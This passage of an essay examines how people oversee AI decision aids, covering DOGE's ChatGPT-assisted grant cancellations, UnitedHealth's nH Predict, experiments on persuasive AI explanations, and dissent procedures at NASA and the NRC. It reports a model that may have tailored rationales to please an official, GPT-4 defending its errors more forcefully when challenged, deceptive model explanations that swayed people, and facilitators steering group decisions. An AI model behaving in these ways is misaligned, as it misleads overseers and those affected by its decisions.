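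On the other reading, Fox and Cavanaugh already wanted to cancel nearly every grant and used ChatGPT to supply the reasons. Before he met NEH's leaders, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "gay", and had sorted grants under the labels "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 Biden-era grants, with about $322 million unspent that the government could "presumably" take back. McDonald understood that the aim was "a clean slate". Fox testified that he used ChatGPT to highlight why a grant might relate to DEI, which is what he would have asked for if he had already decided to cancel it.

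Fox also defended some of the labels as his own opinion. He testified, for example, that a documentary about Jewish women whom the Nazis had used as slave labour was "inherently related to DEI" because it was about marginalised female voices. On that grant, at least, he agreed with ChatGPT rather than just deferring to it.

The grants without a DEI label provide a better test. If the officials were deferring to the tool, they should usually have kept these grants. McMahon counts 1,057 grants that DOGE cancelled as related to DEI. Its cancellation lists contained about 1,477 grants, so roughly 420 must have lacked the label. Cavanaugh agreed that no grant related to DEI could be on the list to keep, so the 40 or so survivors lacked it too. That makes about 460 unlabelled grants, and DOGE cancelled most of them. A label raised the chance of cancellation only from 91% to 100%.

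These numbers are rough, because they come from different lists and some of the labels may reflect the NEH staff's ratings instead of ChatGPT's answers. They still fit the second reading much better. Without ChatGPT, DOGE would probably have cancelled most of the same grants.

McMahon's opinion supports both readings. She writes that DOGE terminated the 1,057 grants for their perceived link to DEI "and that basis alone", which makes the label sound decisive. But in a footnote she describes a second group of grantees, who lost Biden-era grants that nobody had marked as DEI. She also suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred what Fox wanted and supplied rationales to satisfy him. That is possible, but she cites no test of it, and the wording of the question alone could explain many of the odd answers.

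The most likely account combines the two readings. Officials who wanted a clean slate had little reason to care whether any particular ChatGPT explanation was good, so they accepted them all without reading them critically. They had largely decided the outcome themselves and deferred to ChatGPT about the reasons.

This makes the case weaker evidence for the version of the fourth view in which software gradually takes a decision away from a person who means to make it. At NEH, two officials without legal authority took the decision away from a third who had it. ChatGPT helped by producing hundreds of explanations faster than anyone could have written or checked them. The case is stronger evidence that a rule requiring human involvement achieves little by itself, because people were involved at every step. Fox wrote the question, he and Cavanaugh controlled the lists, and McDonald let his name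 be used.

Green's remedy would have exposed the problem if anyone had applied it. Fox had no evidence that ChatGPT could do the job, and a trial on fifty grants that NEH's staff had already rated would have shown how readily it returned a "yes". But DOGE was already ignoring a law about who decides on grants, and would probably have ignored a rule about testing software too.

### Nursing care and a 1% target

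Fox and Cavanaugh overruled McDonald openly. An organisation can also leave the final say formally intact but penalise people for using it. Reporters and patients' families have accused the American health insurer UnitedHealth of doing this with a tool called nH Predict. The tool compares a patient with earlier ones to estimate how long they will need nursing or rehabilitation care after leaving hospital. NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, used it when managing care for insurers that run private plans under Medicare, the US public programme for older people.

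*Denied by AI* (2023), an investigation of the tool by Casey Ross and Bob Herman for the health news site STAT, describes an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder. The algorithm estimated that she would need 16.6 days in a nursing home, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although she was in severe pain and couldn't dress herself. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision speculative and found that the insurer owed her for further weeks of care. The finding concerns one patient, and her insurer was not UnitedHealth.

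Later that year, in *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care*, Ross and Herman reported that NaviHealth's managers wanted staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the tool's estimates, and tightened this target to 1% in 2023. Employees who missed it risked discipline or dismissal. Ross and Herman's sources were internal documents and former employees.

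For a stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. Managers may have applied the target to an average over many patients, but it would still be very tight. Suppose an employee handles 100 patients with an average estimate of 17 days, and the tool is right on average, but individual needs vary around the estimates with a standard deviation of six days. If she gives every patient exactly the care they need, chance will typically move her average by about 0.6 days, or 3.5%. She would meet a 3% target about 60% of the time and a 1% target only 22% of the time. To meet the 1% target reliably, she would have to adjust some patients' care to fit the tool's estimates.

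She could still disagree with the tool about any one patient. But if she kept that patient for an extra week, she would have to send others home early or risk her job. An officer who has to write a reason for every override is also penalized for disagreeing, but far less heavily.

Patients' families sued in Minnesota in November 2023. Their complaint in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement. It also alleges that the tool has a 90% error rate, because about nine in ten of the refusals that patients appeal are reversed. This misuses the reversal rate, because only about 0.2% of patients appeal, according to the complaint, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to do so. Out of every 10,000 refusals, patients would appeal 20 and win 18, which is almost no evidence about the other 9,980. The true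 error rate could be far below 90% and still be unacceptable.

UnitedHealth says that nH Predict doesn't make coverage decisions. The company describes the tool as a guide that helps care providers and families plan for what a patient will need. It says that it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, because the insurer had stated in its documents that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so he did not rule on whether nH Predict had replaced anyone's judgement.

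UnitedHealth's reply and STAT's reporting could both be correct. A doctor may have signed every refusal under Medicare's criteria while the targets discouraged the staff handling the cases from departing from the tool's estimates. NaviHealth's data could help show whether they did. If stays moved closer to the estimates when the target went from 3% to 1%, and neither the patients nor the tool had changed, the target was probably influencing patients' care.

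## Can people tell a sound objection from a false one?

Even if the hospital's officer has time to think and nobody penalises her for disagreeing with the AI reviewer, her final say protects patients only if she can tell a sound objection from a false one. The advisory view assumes this ability. So does a rule that holds a plan until someone answers the objection, because whoever clears the plan must judge whether the answer is good enough.

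She doesn't have to be right every time, but she does have to beat a simple rule. In the earlier example, the reviewer objected to 260 of 1,000 plans, and 80 of the objections were sound. Let *h* be the share of sound objections she acts on, and *f* the share of false ones. With *L* again the loss from a flawed launch and *D* the cost of a needless stop, the total loss is

20·*L* + 80·(1 − *h*)·*L* + 180·*f*·*D*.

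The terms cover the 20 flawed plans that drew no objection, the sound objections she overrode and the sound plans she stopped. For patient records, where *L* = 10*D*, obeying every objection gives a total loss of 380*D*. To do better, she must override false objections more than 4.4 times as often as sound ones. For room-booking software, where *L* = *D*, the better simple rule is to ignore the reviewer, which gives a total loss of 100*D*. To improve on that, she must act on sound objections more than 2.25 times as often as on false ones. An officer who acted on 80% of sound objections and 60% of false ones could tell them apart to some extent, but she would do worse than the simple rule in both cases.

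### Two and a half minutes per start-up

The experiment closest to a go/no-go decision took place at MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that gives money and support to start-ups working on social problems. It receives more than 2,000 applications a year, and its staff reject about half of them in a first screening. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, had 228 people screen 48 applications to the 2024 health challenge, including 72 experts (MIT Solve's staff, reviewers and affiliates) and 156 students or recent graduates.

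The researchers randomly assigned each person to two of three conditions. In one, people saw no AI recommendation. In another, they saw whether GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, recommended passing or rejecting the application. In the third, they also saw GPT-4's written reasons. Everyone could read the full application, and a timer counted down from two and a half minutes.

GPT-4 recommended rejecting 28 of the 48. It applied MIT Solve's five criteria, three of which are factual, such as whether the start-up has at least a prototype. The other two are matters of judgement, such as whether the application is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. The table gives the share of screeners' decisions that matched GPT-4's recommendation:

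| GPT-4's recommendation | Not shown | Shown | Shown with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject (all) | 38% | 60% | 65% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a matter of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The "not shown" column gives a baseline, because people would have agreed with GPT-4 some of the time anyway. Seeing a "reject" raised agreement by 22 percentage points, and seeing the reasons as well added another 5. The reasons made no measurable difference on factual criteria, such as whether there was a prototype, which screeners could check in the application. They added about 12 points on matters of judgement, which were harder to check.

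GPT-4's advice was good on average. Lane and colleagues compared the screeners' decisions with ratings from MIT Solve's judges. Without AI, the applications that people passed scored 0.15 points higher for innovativeness than those they rejected. The gap grew to 0.37 points when people saw GPT-4's recommendation and 0.31 when they also saw its reasons. A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), also concludes that both AI groups did better than people alone, and that the reasons increased compliance without improving quality.

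Screeners were more likely to follow a wrong "reject" from GPT-4 when they saw its reasons. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, gives figures in an ESSEC Knowledge podcast, *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting an application that experts rated highly, screeners overrode it about 80% of the time if they saw only the recommendation, and 40% of the time if they also saw the reasons.

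That striking result may rest on very few applications. The reasons raised compliance by only 5 points across all of GPT-4's rejections, but by 40 points on the wrong ones. If they had no effect on compliance with the correct rejections, about one rejection in eight was wrong, which is three or four applications. More rejections could have been wrong only if the reasons made people override correct ones more often, which would be odd.

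On the same assumption, screeners followed about 66% of the correct rejections whether or not they saw reasons. Without reasons, they followed correct rejections 3.3 times as often as wrong ones, which would be enough for the room-booking software. They overrode wrong rejections 2.3 times as often as correct ones, which would be too low for the patient records. With reasons, both ratios fell to between 1.1 and 1.2, so the screeners could barely tell correct rejections from wrong ones.

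Heather Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the newest version of the paper, which blames GPT-4's reasons for "substituting persuasive text for independent verification." The timings in the earlier version fit this, since people took about as long with the reasons as without them and so probably spent less time reading the application when they had reasons to read. People who clicked around more were also more likely to override GPT-4's factual rejections when they had its reasons. But they chose how much to click, and some may have clicked more because they already disagreed and were looking for support.

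The lost applications may also have been unusual, since Lane and colleagues report some evidence that the reasons led people to reject promising but unconventional ideas. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes research in which people associated novelty with impracticality even when they said they valued creativity. Someone who feels uneasy about an odd idea may welcome a well-written reason to reject it.

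### Right decision, wrong reason

The quality of the objections also limits how well people can judge. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes an AI tool that MIT Solve later used for real screening. The tool passed some applications, rejected others and sent the uncertain ones to staff. When staff audited 80 of its decisions, they agreed with 70. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed an application that staff would have rejected. MIT Solve considers this the safer kind of error because a weak application can still be rejected at the next stage.

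In the other two cases, the tool had rejected an application that people passed. Staff looked again and decided that the tool had been right about one. They thought it was wrong about the other, although that application would not have reached the semi-final.

These results are good, but they cover the easier cases, because the tool had sent the uncertain ones to people. MIT Solve also doesn't say how many of the 80 decisions were rejections, so the share of rejections that were wrong is unknown. The AAAI pilot similarly reported no false-alarm rate.

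The tool's reasons were much less reliable than its decisions. When the tool and staff both rejected an application, staff judged at least one of the tool's stated reasons incorrect 53% of the time. They considered 63% of its longer written explanations clear and accurate enough to send to applicants, but MIT Solve is not yet ready to send them.

This is a problem for a rule that holds a plan until someone answers the objection. Suppose the AI reviewer is right that the hospital shouldn't switch systems on Friday, but gives the missing doses as its reason, and a pharmacist finds that all 212 belong to dummy patients. He correctly clears the objection, and the switch fails for a reason that wasn't in the report. Holding plans for unstated reasons would be worse, because nobody could answer them. But if a tool's recommendations are right more often than its reasons, the officer should remain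 somewhat more cautious than she would be after a report with no objections, and perhaps have someone look for other faults before Friday.

False reasons can also make people distrust a tool that is usually right about which plans are flawed. An officer who checks five objections and finds a false reason in each will probably ignore the sixth, even if four of the five plans were flawed.

### Persuasive and sound

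A sound objection identifies a real flaw, but an objection can persuade people to act even when the flaw isn't real. In the formula, better judgement raises *h* or lowers *f*, while persuasion tends to raise both.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tried to separate the two. They recruited 320 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Half guessed from a few facts whether a person earned more than a certain amount, and the rest guessed whether a student would pass a course. Each person judged twenty cases with the help of predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right roughly 67% to 76% of the time. Depending on their group, people saw the predictions alone, with neutral reasons, with persuasive reasons or with extremely persuasive ones.

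The reasons made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the predictions more often when they came with neutral reasons, but the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. Extremely persuasive reasons made people slower and didn't increase compliance further, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. So an ordinary, sensible-looking paragraph from an AI reviewer is enough to make people follow it more often, even when it is wrong.

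Participants could check little because they knew only a stranger's age, education and marital status, whereas the officer can phone a colleague to find out more. Marusich and colleagues' separate analysis of right and wrong predictions was also exploratory, so that result needs replication. But it resembles what happened at MIT Solve, with different people, a different model and a different task.

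Deliberately misleading reasons can be worse. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and others in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones did. A vendor has no obvious motive to make its AI reviewer deceptive. But it may well tune the tool on customers' ratings, and customers could prefer confident explanations to cautious ones.

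People have some ability to tell good advice from bad without being given reasons. In the pilot study for *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants followed correct recommendations more often than incorrect ones even when they saw no explanation. The participants in Marusich and colleagues' experiment did too, and giving them reasons seems to have weakened this ability.

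Explanations can also lead people to override an AI more often without making their overrides more accurate. The McCombs School of Business's *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which some explanations showed the AI relying on gender and others on facts relevant to the task. People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate.

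An AI reviewer that gives no reasons leaves the officer with "Do not proceed" and nothing to check, so it makes more sense to ask for reasons that take less work to check than the decision itself. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, people are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task. In one experiment it describes, participants could check an AI's summary of a passage by doing the reading task themselves or by studying the AI's explanation. Both were equally hard, and people tended to accept the AI's answer without doing either.

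A list of the 212 order numbers would pass this test, because a pharmacist can look up ten of them in a few minutes. Three paragraphs about the risks of medication errors would not, since checking them takes as much expertise as reviewing the plan.

Asking the AI reviewer to justify itself is a poor substitute for checking the log. *AI doesn't just make mistakes. It defends them*, by Ferrazzi and Smith, describes a Harvard working paper on 72 consultants who used GPT-4 for a business problem. When the consultants tried to validate its output, GPT-4 responded with more forceful arguments for it. If the officer asks the AI reviewer whether it is sure about the doses, it may repeat a mistake more persuasively.

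### Groups and artificial devil's advocates

Discussing a serious objection in a meeting, as many organisations would, may not help by itself. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, cite earlier work by some of the same researchers in which groups over-relied on AI more than individuals did. They suggest that some members anchor on the AI's answer while others go along with the group to avoid conflict.

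Their remedy was a second AI that argued the other side. Groups of Prolific volunteers predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member first read eight facts about a defendant and made a private prediction. The group then saw a prediction from an AI model called RiskComp, discussed the case and decided by majority.

The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few earlier offences out of RiskComp's training data. RiskComp was right 66% of the time overall but only 48% of the time for those defendants. In some groups, the language model GPT-3.5 acted as devil's advocate, arguing against either RiskComp's prediction or the group's majority. It either asked a few questions at the start or took part in the whole discussion.

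Arguing against the majority had no significant effect on how well groups used RiskComp's predictions. Arguing against RiskComp throughout the discussion made groups significantly better at following its correct predictions and rejecting its wrong ones. But this improvement came mainly from ordinary cases, and was much less clear for the defendants on whom RiskComp did worse than a coin toss, where a challenge was most needed.

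Groups with this active challenger performed best but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. Volunteers still rated challengers that joined the discussion as more collaborative and higher quality than ones that only asked questions at the start. A hospital that chose between tools by asking its managers how well their meetings had gone could easily reject the one that helped most.

The experiment suggests that the hospital could use a second model to produce objections to the AI reviewer's report, even when the report lists no problems. The officer would have to remember that this model was instructed to disagree and would object even to a perfect report, so its disagreement alone is no evidence that the report is wrong. Only its specific objections are useful, and someone still has to check them. A human devil's advocate has the same weakness and also risks annoying colleagues,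 which the software does not.

AI can also influence a group without objecting to anything. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two Google DeepMind studies in which groups of three used text chat to divide a donation budget between charities, with $7,200 of real money at stake. One study, with 204 people, compared three language models as facilitators. The other, with 675 people, compared several ways of facilitating against having no facilitator.

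The facilitators didn't significantly improve agreement in either study, but they shifted some charities' shares of the budget by up to 5.5 percentage points. The studies can't show that the groups' decisions got worse, because there is no correct way to divide money between charities.

Parisi and colleagues' participants were poor judges of what the facilitator was doing. They preferred having one, mainly because they said it made the discussion more inclusive, but neither the survey nor the transcripts showed that people took part more equally. The facilitator didn't measurably improve agreement either. Participants also reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitator was steering the outcome. Chiang and colleagues' volunteers, by contrast, thought least of their own decisions when the AI had helped them most. People's impressions are therefore a bad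 measure of whether an AI has improved a decision.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's view

After the MIT Solve experiment, several screeners suggested forming an opinion before seeing the AI's recommendation. Lane and colleagues thought this could preserve independent judgement, especially on criteria that aren't factual, but would take more time and effort.

Some evidence supports this kind of remedy. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested "cognitive forcing", which means making people think before they can accept a tool's answer. According to Chiang and colleagues, this led people to engage more thoughtfully and reduced over-reliance. But their own experiment shows that a private first opinion isn't enough. All their groups made private predictions before seeing RiskComp's, and the devil's advocate still had plenty of room to improve the results.

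People may also find it hard to give up an early opinion. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people check AI answers, asked participants which of two answers they leaned towards before showing them the AI's. As the title suggests, the danger is that people accept the AI's answer when it matches their own and look for faults when it doesn't.

This danger is greater at a go/no-go point than in a screening exercise. A screener who opens an application has no stake in it, so writing down a first opinion has little downside and protects her from the AI's influence. The hospital's officer has worked on the switch for months and already has an opinion. Asking her to write "go" on Wednesday afternoon would only make it harder for her to change her mind that evening.

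She would do better to write down beforehand what would change her mind. For example, she could decide on Monday that more than 50 unexplained missing doses would stop the switch. If the report then lists 212 missing doses, she only has to find out whether anyone can explain them, and the limit stays at 50 however persuasive the report is. This works only for problems she can foresee. For others, she could ask someone with no stake in the plan, such as a pharmacist from another hospital, to record an opinion before reading the AI reviewer's.

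### Evidence without a recommendation

Another remedy is to show the decision owner only the evidence for and against each option and withhold the AI's recommendation. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared this with an ordinary recommendation and with an explanation without a recommendation. Its measure of over-reliance, the tendency to go along with the AI when it is wrong, averaged 73.9 when people saw a recommendation and 53.3 when they saw evidence for and against. Seeing the evidence instead of a recommendation did not make them slower.

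However, it also fell to 54.2 with the explanation alone, so nearly all the benefit came from removing the recommendation rather than from arranging the evidence by option. This is convenient for the hospital, which can remove a line from a report more easily than it can redesign the tool.

Hiding the recommendation also makes people miss more good advice. Under-reliance, the tendency to reject the AI's advice when it is right, was lowest among people who saw a recommendation. Whether hiding it is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Suppose that the over-reliance scores are percentages, and that hiding the recommendation would lower the officer's *f* by the same 20.6 points. In the worked example, this would avoid about 37 needless stops per 1,000 plans. For the room-booking software, the share of sound objections she misses could rise by up to 46 percentage points before the change did more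 harm than good. For the patient records, where a missed flaw is ten times as bad as a needless stop, it could rise by only 4.6 points.

So hiding the recommendation is a good idea for routine decisions but risky when a plan is dangerous. For the patient records, the hospital could compromise by showing the officer the findings first, then revealing the recommendation once she has written down what she intends to do about them but can still change her mind. This would combine two remedies that researchers have tested separately, so the hospital shouldn't assume that the benefits add up.

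### Practice on known errors

People might also learn to recognise false objections by practising on cases with known answers. Berger and colleagues found that people who received explanations and correct answers tended to do better, though the estimate was uncertain. In a newer study, however, Marusich and colleagues told all participants after each case whether they had chosen correctly, and the groups that saw reasons still did no better than the group that saw only predictions. Each person practised on just 26 cases, including six warm-ups. The experiment also had no comparison group without feedback, so it can't show whether feedback helped.

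Practice may be more useful for keeping people alert. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that as AI becomes more reliable, organisations find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to check it. A manager who accepts every objection unread will look competent for a long time if only one in 200 is false. The hospital will soon catch him if it secretly adds false objections to reports on old plans, so that one in ten is false.

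The added errors have to resemble real ones. A manager who learns to spot planted objections because they are crude or always concern medication will gain only confidence from the exercise. The hospital would also have to keep the exercise away from live plans, where a planted objection could delay a switch or distract staff from a real fault.

### Online volunteers and expert teams

Much of this evidence comes from lay people doing small tasks. Marusich and colleagues' participants finished twenty cases in about twenty minutes for $5, and Chiang and colleagues' groups judged strangers from eight facts. The models are also old. Marusich and colleagues compared their GPT-4o explanations with those of newer models and don't expect very different results, but they haven't tested this on people.

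The MIT Solve experiment is the main exception, because nearly a third of its participants were experts who knew the programme. They were about as susceptible as the students when GPT-4 recommended rejection, so knowing the field may not be enough to protect people from a persuasive objection. But an expert with two and a half minutes can't use most of her expertise. She can't question the applicant, run a test or discuss the case with a colleague who remembers a similar one.

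An expert team with an evening and access to the log could do much better, as the shuttle engineers did when they found out that the impact tests had used the wrong particles. It could also do worse in a way these experiments can't reveal, because a hospital team reviewing its own plan has reasons to find an objection unconvincing, whereas screeners at MIT Solve had not designed the start-ups they judged. In the experiments, people were mostly too willing to follow the AI, but a team that is proud of its plan and behind schedule may be too willing to dismiss the AI's objections.

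Organisations can find out which mistake their teams make. The test on old plans with false objections added would measure *f* but not *h*, and a team that dismissed every objection would get a perfect score. The test also needs sound objections, preferably about flaws that later caused trouble, and a team that doesn't know how the plans turned out. Ten objections of each kind would reveal only a large difference. A hospital chain could pool results from several sites and, within a year or two, have a fair idea of whether its officers' final say is better than a simple rule.

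## Does recording dissent and confidence change decisions?

A hospital chain can pool results from several sites only if its officers write down what each AI reviewer reported, what they decided and why, before anyone knows how the plans turned out. Memory is unreliable here, because someone who knows that a switch failed can easily misremember having doubted it. People who recommend decision records usually also expect that an officer who has to write down an objection, and her reason for rejecting it, will decide more carefully and sometimes differently.

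There is little direct evidence on this question. In the trial of painkiller alerts, making clinicians respond to a warning changed nothing, though responding took far less thought than writing a reason. The case for recording dissent and confidence rests mostly on agencies that have long had rules for written dissent and on experiments about how people behave when they expect to explain themselves.

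### Five stages and a name

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an unusually full decision record. They write mainly about AI companies but want hospitals, banks and ministries to keep the same record. It covers five stages: where the evidence came from, which objections people raised before the decision, who made the decision, how far anyone could still halt or reverse the plan, and the result. The decision's owner completes the first four before anyone acts.

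For the hospital's switch, the evidence would be the trial-run logs and the AI reviewer's report. The challenges would include the objection about missing doses and any worries from the night staff. The entry on undoing the decision is easy to overlook but may be the most useful. If the hospital can return to its old system until Saturday evening, going ahead on Friday is a smaller commitment than it seems, and the staff know how long they have to check for missing doses.

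The owner has to be a person, because nobody can question a committee or a job title afterwards. Rosenbacke and colleagues want her to be senior enough for her approval to carry authority. They don't want her blamed for a failure of the whole institution, so the record also lists who supplied the evidence and who objected.

People who object are protected. Their pay and promotion must not depend on the plan going ahead, and only an independent supervisor sees their names. The supervisor reads the full record, while the public sees a summary. The names of people who override a warning are not kept confidential. In a hospital, the board's safety committee could act as the supervisor. The project team would then know that someone had objected but not who, although in a team of eight they could probably guess.

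The record lists each challenge and whether the owner accepted, overrode or ignored it. Serious harm, or a credible sign that the process failed, leads to a review. The reviewers judge the owner by whether she disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and avoided retaliating against the critic, not by whether the plan worked. She can use the record to defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly, but not a decision to ignore a warning without giving a reason. Rosenbacke and colleagues chose to judge the process because judging people by results can make them avoid difficult cases, as when a surgeon refuses the sickest patients to keep his death rate down.

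The four questions are necessary but too easy to satisfy. An officer could disclose everything, admit her uncertainty, treat the critic kindly and still write a foolish answer to the warning. Someone on the review has to know enough about medication orders to recognize that.

Rosenbacke and colleagues expect two failures if an organisation adopts the record half-heartedly. If nothing can follow from a review, "the name is decoration". And if staff enter the challenge after the decision, the record shows only that someone listened to the dissent, not that it could have changed anything. An objection made in time can also be powerless, like the acting chairman's email in the grants case. The number of decisions that changed after a challenge is a better sign that challenges matter, and Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that organisations publish it. An officer could inflate that number with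 trivial changes, but if it stays at zero for years, the challenges are probably just a formality.

Nobody has tested this proposal as a whole. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that theory explains the form of their measures but does not establish that the measures will work. They also disclose that three of the four of them develop tools for this kind of decision review.

### Refining a draft or replacing a decision

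Suppose the AI reviewer recommends delaying the whole switch. The officer might delay only the wards where doses are missing, which refines the recommendation, or go ahead everywhere, which replaces it. If the hospital counts both as overrides, it may conclude that its officers reject most of the reviewer's recommendations when they are mostly refining them. It would also learn less about the reviewer, because a refinement suggests that the reviewer found a real problem but misjudged its extent.

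*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard format for recording what a person changes in an AI's work. The software stores each override as a "diff", a comparison of the AI's draft with the person's version, along with a reason and tags. In one example, an AI agent drafts a reply to a customer who wants a refund. The human reviewer edits the wording, which is a refinement, but also changes the refund amount and records this as a goodwill adjustment. If the company stored only the final reply, nobody could later tell what the reviewer had contributed.

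The protocol also records when someone deliberately declines to decide, and distinguishes this from silence or a timeout. Developers on GitHub left thousands of Copilot comments open without replying. Under this protocol, those who had read a comment and chosen not to rule on it could have said so.

Each stored override carries a content hash, a short code calculated from its text. Changing a word produces a different code, so a later reader can detect the edit. Entries go into a log that people can add to but not rewrite. An officer therefore couldn't add an answer to Thursday's record the following week without leaving a trace, which helps with the backdating that Rosenbacke and colleagues fear. It doesn't help if she argues with the pharmacist by phone and a clerk types up the argument after the switch, because the log would then preserve an entry that was already written late. Shahid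 and colleagues describe the protocol as a draft ready for experiments and early pilots. It keeps evidence about decisions, but that doesn't establish whether it improves them.

### Formal Dissent at NASA

NASA has had rules for written disagreement for years, and its accidents gave it reason to write them. In *Dissenting Opinions*, the agency acknowledges that before some of these accidents, people held technically sound views that never reached the decision makers.

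NASA's governance directive (NASA, 2023) lets a team member agree with any decision, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a Formal Dissent. The agency called this a "Dissenting Opinion" until 2020, according to NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023). The dissenter must explicitly ask for the dissent to be recorded and resolved. Both sides then write down together the facts they agree on and what each recommends and why, and present this to the next level of management. If the dissenter isn't satisfied, she can appeal as far as the Administrator, the agency's head.

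A manager who rejects a dissent must explain the decision to the person who raised it and to the managers above. The second explanation is the more important safeguard. Before the Challenger launch, Stanley Reinartz decided not to pass on the contractor's concerns, and his superiors never heard them. Under the present rule, a manager in his position would have to tell his superiors about a Formal Dissent and explain why he disagreed with it. But the rule works only if somebody raises a Formal Dissent, and a contractor's engineers on a late-night call might not think to do so.

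Writing down the agreed facts together is a good practice that a hospital could adopt in ten minutes. The officer and the pharmacist may both accept that 212 doses are missing and disagree only about whether printed charts are a safe substitute. Once they see this, they can stop arguing about the log.

Any employee can get a hearing through a Formal Dissent, but its steps include no deadline and do not pause the plan. The director of a NASA centre can ask for a faster hearing. A separate rule has more force because it lets certain people withhold an agreement that the plan needs. Nobody may accept a risk to safety or mission success without the formal agreement of NASA's Technical Authorities, who are specialists in engineering, safety and health and are funded separately from the projects they oversee. If the risk is to human life, the people who would take it, or their representatives,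 must also agree.

NASA also requires a dissent to rest on a clear and sound rationale rather than "vague or unyielding opposition". This protects managers from endless objections, but early warnings are often vague, and an engineer who senses a problem before she can describe it may keep quiet. The requirement would restrain an AI reviewer less, because it can write a clear rationale for almost any objection. Someone would still have to check whether the rationale is sound.

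The directive describes what NASA expects of its managers. It contains no figures on how many people raise dissents or how many of those dissents change a decision.

### The cost of disagreeing at a nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two procedures for written disagreement. Employees use the Non-Concurrence Process to object to a document that is still in draft, which makes it the closer of the two to an objection at a go/no-go point. They submit a Differing Professional Opinion when they disagree with a position the agency has already established, which is more like an appeal.

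The NRC's procedure for differing opinions, revised in July 2023, places heavy obligations on the person who decides (NRC, 2023). An employee who disagrees with an agency position submits a written statement of that position and her own. The programme's manager may first try to settle the dispute informally, with a goal of ten business days. If that fails, a panel of knowledgeable employees with no part in the issue investigates it. The employee who disagreed has a say in who sits on the panel. A senior official reads the panel's report, gives the employee a decision with reasons, and assigns any follow-up work with completion dates. The employee can then appeal.

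The NRC aims to finish the procedure in 135 business days, plus 77 for an appeal, or about ten months in all. Managers must act sooner if a submission seems to have immediate safety significance, and the NRC stresses that its time limits are only goals. Even so, an officer who gets a report on Wednesday evening and has a deadline on Thursday couldn't use this procedure. It would better suit a dispute about a standing rule, such as whether every unexplained missing dose should hold a switch.

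The NRC forbids reprisals against people who disagree and tells managers to consider rewarding those whose dissent proves valuable, but many employees have apparently not trusted these assurances. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, surveys found that only 15% of the workforce would be willing to raise a safety concern through a differing opinion, and that 53% said their co-workers would not use non-concurrence. In 2015, 13% said fear of reprisal would stop them from disclosing a suspected violation of the law.

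The Union of Concerned Scientists is a long-standing critic of the agency, and the 15% may have had reasons other than fear. The NRC tells staff to try an informal conversation first, so some employees may expect to settle things that way. The 53% were guessing about other people. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for the answer the 13% gave, because they were talking about breaches of the law.

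*NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) reports that Renee Pedersen, who had managed both procedures for years, wrote a 100-page study of reprisal that the NRC circulated internally in January 2018. The study included surveys of employees who had submitted differing opinions. Utility Dive reported that every respondent to the 2016 survey felt excluded from work and passed over for advancement.

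"Every response" might mean five people or fifty. Someone who lost an argument with her managers may also blame it for a promotion she would have missed anyway, so the survey doesn't prove that the NRC punished anyone. But colleagues who see a dissenter sidelined will conclude that dissent is risky, even if she wasn't being punished.

The NRC responded by collecting complaints about its procedures and drafting recommendations to address the most common ones. It cited both that project and the reprisal study when it revised the rules in 2023. The new rules added the early attempt at a settlement and updated the time limits. These changes are sensible, but it isn't clear that a faster procedure protects dissenters from being passed over for promotion.

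The Project On Government Oversight's *Stifling Dissent* finds few public cases in which an American agency changed or seriously reconsidered a policy because of a dissent channel. Successes may be less visible than failures, since a manager can quietly fix a draft after a non-concurrence. *Stifling Dissent* also distinguishes channels that only make leaders aware of a dissent from those that investigate and settle it. NASA and the NRC have the second kind, which agencies mostly use for technical disputes.

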